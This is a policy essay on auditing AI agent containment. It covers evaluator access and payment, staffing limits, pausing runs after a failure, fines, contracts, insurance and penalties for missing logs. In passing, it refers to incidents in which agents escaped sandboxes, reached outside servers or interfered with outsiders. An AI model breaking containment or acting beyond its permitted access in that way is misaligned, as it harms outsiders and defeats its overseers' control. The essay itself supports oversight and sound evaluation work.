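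There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For about half, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

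An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could collect a fee from every developer, assign evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of the attacks. Random assignment would be harder, because far fewer engineers can attack a frontier laboratory's sandbox than can measure smoke from a chimney. If only three organisations are capable, a developer will soon be assigned the same evaluator again. Repeat tests would still work in that case, and would matter more.

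### What the auditor cannot see

A lack of access can limit an evaluator as much as a lack of money. OpenAI's assessors cannot read its internal Slack messages, and if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". For example, an evaluator who asked for the package server's design would have learned that it supplied packages, but an engineer from the team that saw the agents' messages in May could have explained that it did more than that.

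Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it separately. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The restriction is a reasonable safeguard against rumours, but it gives the company under review some control over the evidence.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. AI companies have secrets to protect, and CNA reports that they fear evaluators will carry information to rivals. During the METR and Redwood pilot, the evaluators worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. A regulator could accept limits on copying and publication more easily than limits on what evaluators may see, because an unpublished finding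 can still lead to a repair.

Employees may hesitate to talk even where the rules permit it. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of passing sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties, and OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Whoever is right, an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator about a strange message on a server now has a reason to ask a lawyer first. A law could reduce this doubt by protecting anything an employee tells an appointed evaluator about a containment failure.

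### Too few people, and evaluators that need evaluating

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The volume of material supports his objection. Six evaluators each reading 20 transcripts a day would need 1,175 working days, well over four years, to read the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review.

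Evaluators therefore use AI systems to read for them. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Planting violations is one way to measure how much an AI reader misses, as it is for a monitor.

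A small team of evaluators cannot read every transcript, but it can do better by choosing a narrower task, such as attacking one boundary, planting a few violations and checking whether staff stop them. One reason to write precise requirements is that a team that has to decide what "contained" means will have less time to test whether the agent is contained.

Evaluators also run dangerous tests, and the failures at Irregular and the AI Security Institute show that experts in testing models can still set up unsound test environments. An organisation that uses a capable agent to attack a containment boundary should meet the same containment requirement as a developer, and someone else should check that it does. The contract must also specify who confirms that the connection is closed before each run, since an audit of Anthropic's or Irregular's documents alone might not have revealed their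 misunderstanding.

### Pausing, and proof before restart

An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million. He could hide them because he also controlled the office that recorded his trades. Observer notes that an internal audit had identified this weakness the year before the collapse, and that managers did not deal with it promptly.

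The most direct consequence of a containment failure is stopping the runs that depend on the failed boundary. OpenAI did this voluntarily after the Hugging Face incident. It paused work in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, built a more restricted way to run code, and assessed each workload before resuming it. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security reports that the higher security standards brought significant costs and delays.

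A pause protects outsiders immediately and, like disconnection by default, leaves the organisation to prove that it is safe to continue. But OpenAI decided for itself which workloads to stop and what evidence was enough to resume them. A law could leave the emergency decision with the company, which can act fastest, and require an independent tester to attack the repaired boundary before the riskiest runs resume. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a much broader order that would halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approves its guardrails. That would also stop work unrelated to the failed control.

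### Fines and liability

The maximum fines vary widely. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a failure when the framework is vaguely worded. Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

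Courts decide liability after harm has occurred. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A court examining such claims could clarify what reasonable containment means, but probably years after the agents involved had gone out of use.

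Thezvi argues that some interference with outsiders might be acceptable if the damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but that this does not extend to unbounded damage. Liability can make a company pay for a stolen database, but it cannot remedy harm that exceeds the company's means, so agents capable of such harm need verification before they run.

### Contracts and insurance

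A business can impose consequences by contract, without waiting for a law. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends that a contract set out an agent's "authorized action profile": its purpose, the systems and data it can use, what it may do alone, what needs approval and what is forbidden. The contract can also require sandboxing, limits on transactions and logs that show whether the agent stayed within the profile, and can state who pays if it did not. For the invoice agent, the profile would forbid changing a supplier's bank details without approval, so even one unapproved change in the log would be a breach.

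Observer also proposes that customers have the right to see the evidence after an incident and to suspend the agent until the supplier fixes the problem. If a retailer's agent is still sending money to a thief, suspending it may be worth more to the retailer than compensation. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms, so the article recommends that the largest banks, retailers and health systems agree on common minimum terms, within the limits of competition law, so that suppliers build to them and smaller customers benefit.

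Insurance can make weak containment more expensive. Cyber insurers made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover, and companies that wanted to stay insured installed it. The AIUC-1 standard might work the same way for agents. An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to care whether a control works, because it pays when the control fails. But it needs to know how often agents fail and what the failures cost. Banks have pooled anonymised records of their losses since 2002, and their database now holds more than a million events. Insurers of AI agents have nothing comparable. A policy may also exclude the rare, very large losses that worry regulators most.

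### Punishing a breach and punishing missing evidence

The law should treat an organisation whose agent escaped differently from one that cannot show whether its agent escaped. It could do this by using Zhao's three possible verdicts on a claim. The consequences in the table are suggestions.

| Verdict | Example | What happens to the runs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The records are complete, and a skilled tester found no way out | They continue until the evidence goes out of date | None |
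| Contradicted | A gateway recorded traffic from the agent to a public website | They stop until the organisation proves the repair | For the breach, according to the harm and what the organisation knew |
| Undecidable | The gateway's log for that week is missing | They pause until a new test succeeds and logging works | For the missing evidence, and more if somebody destroyed it |

A penalty for missing evidence can deter an organisation that a penalty for breach would not. Suppose a developer can save $200,000 by not testing a configuration. It estimates a one in ten chance that the agent will escape and that a regulator will prove it. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of skipping the test is $100,000, so skipping it pays. An inspector who asks for the test results, however, learns at once if there are none. If the regulator inspects a third of all configurations and the fine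 for missing results is also $1 million, the expected cost rises by about $333,000, and the test is now the cheaper choice. In general, the penalty for missing evidence deters on its own when:

chance of inspection × fine > cost of producing the evidence

The two penalties also have to be in proportion. If the penalty is $1 million for a proven breach and $50,000 for a missing log, an organisation that finds proof of a breach in its records would save $950,000 by destroying them. The penalty for deliberately destroying logs should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the breach they might reveal. Accidental loss should carry a smaller penalty, because a heavy fine for every failed disk would mostly punish bad luck, and the pause already gives the organisation a reason to keep a second copy.

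European law partly follows this logic. A supplier of general-purpose models that withholds documents, or refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties. For high-risk systems, failing to keep the required logs carries the general maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, but giving an authority incomplete or misleading information carries a maximum of only 1% or €7.5 million. A large provider whose logs prove a serious breach might therefore risk less by handing over an incomplete set, unless the authority can obtain the missing records elsewhere.
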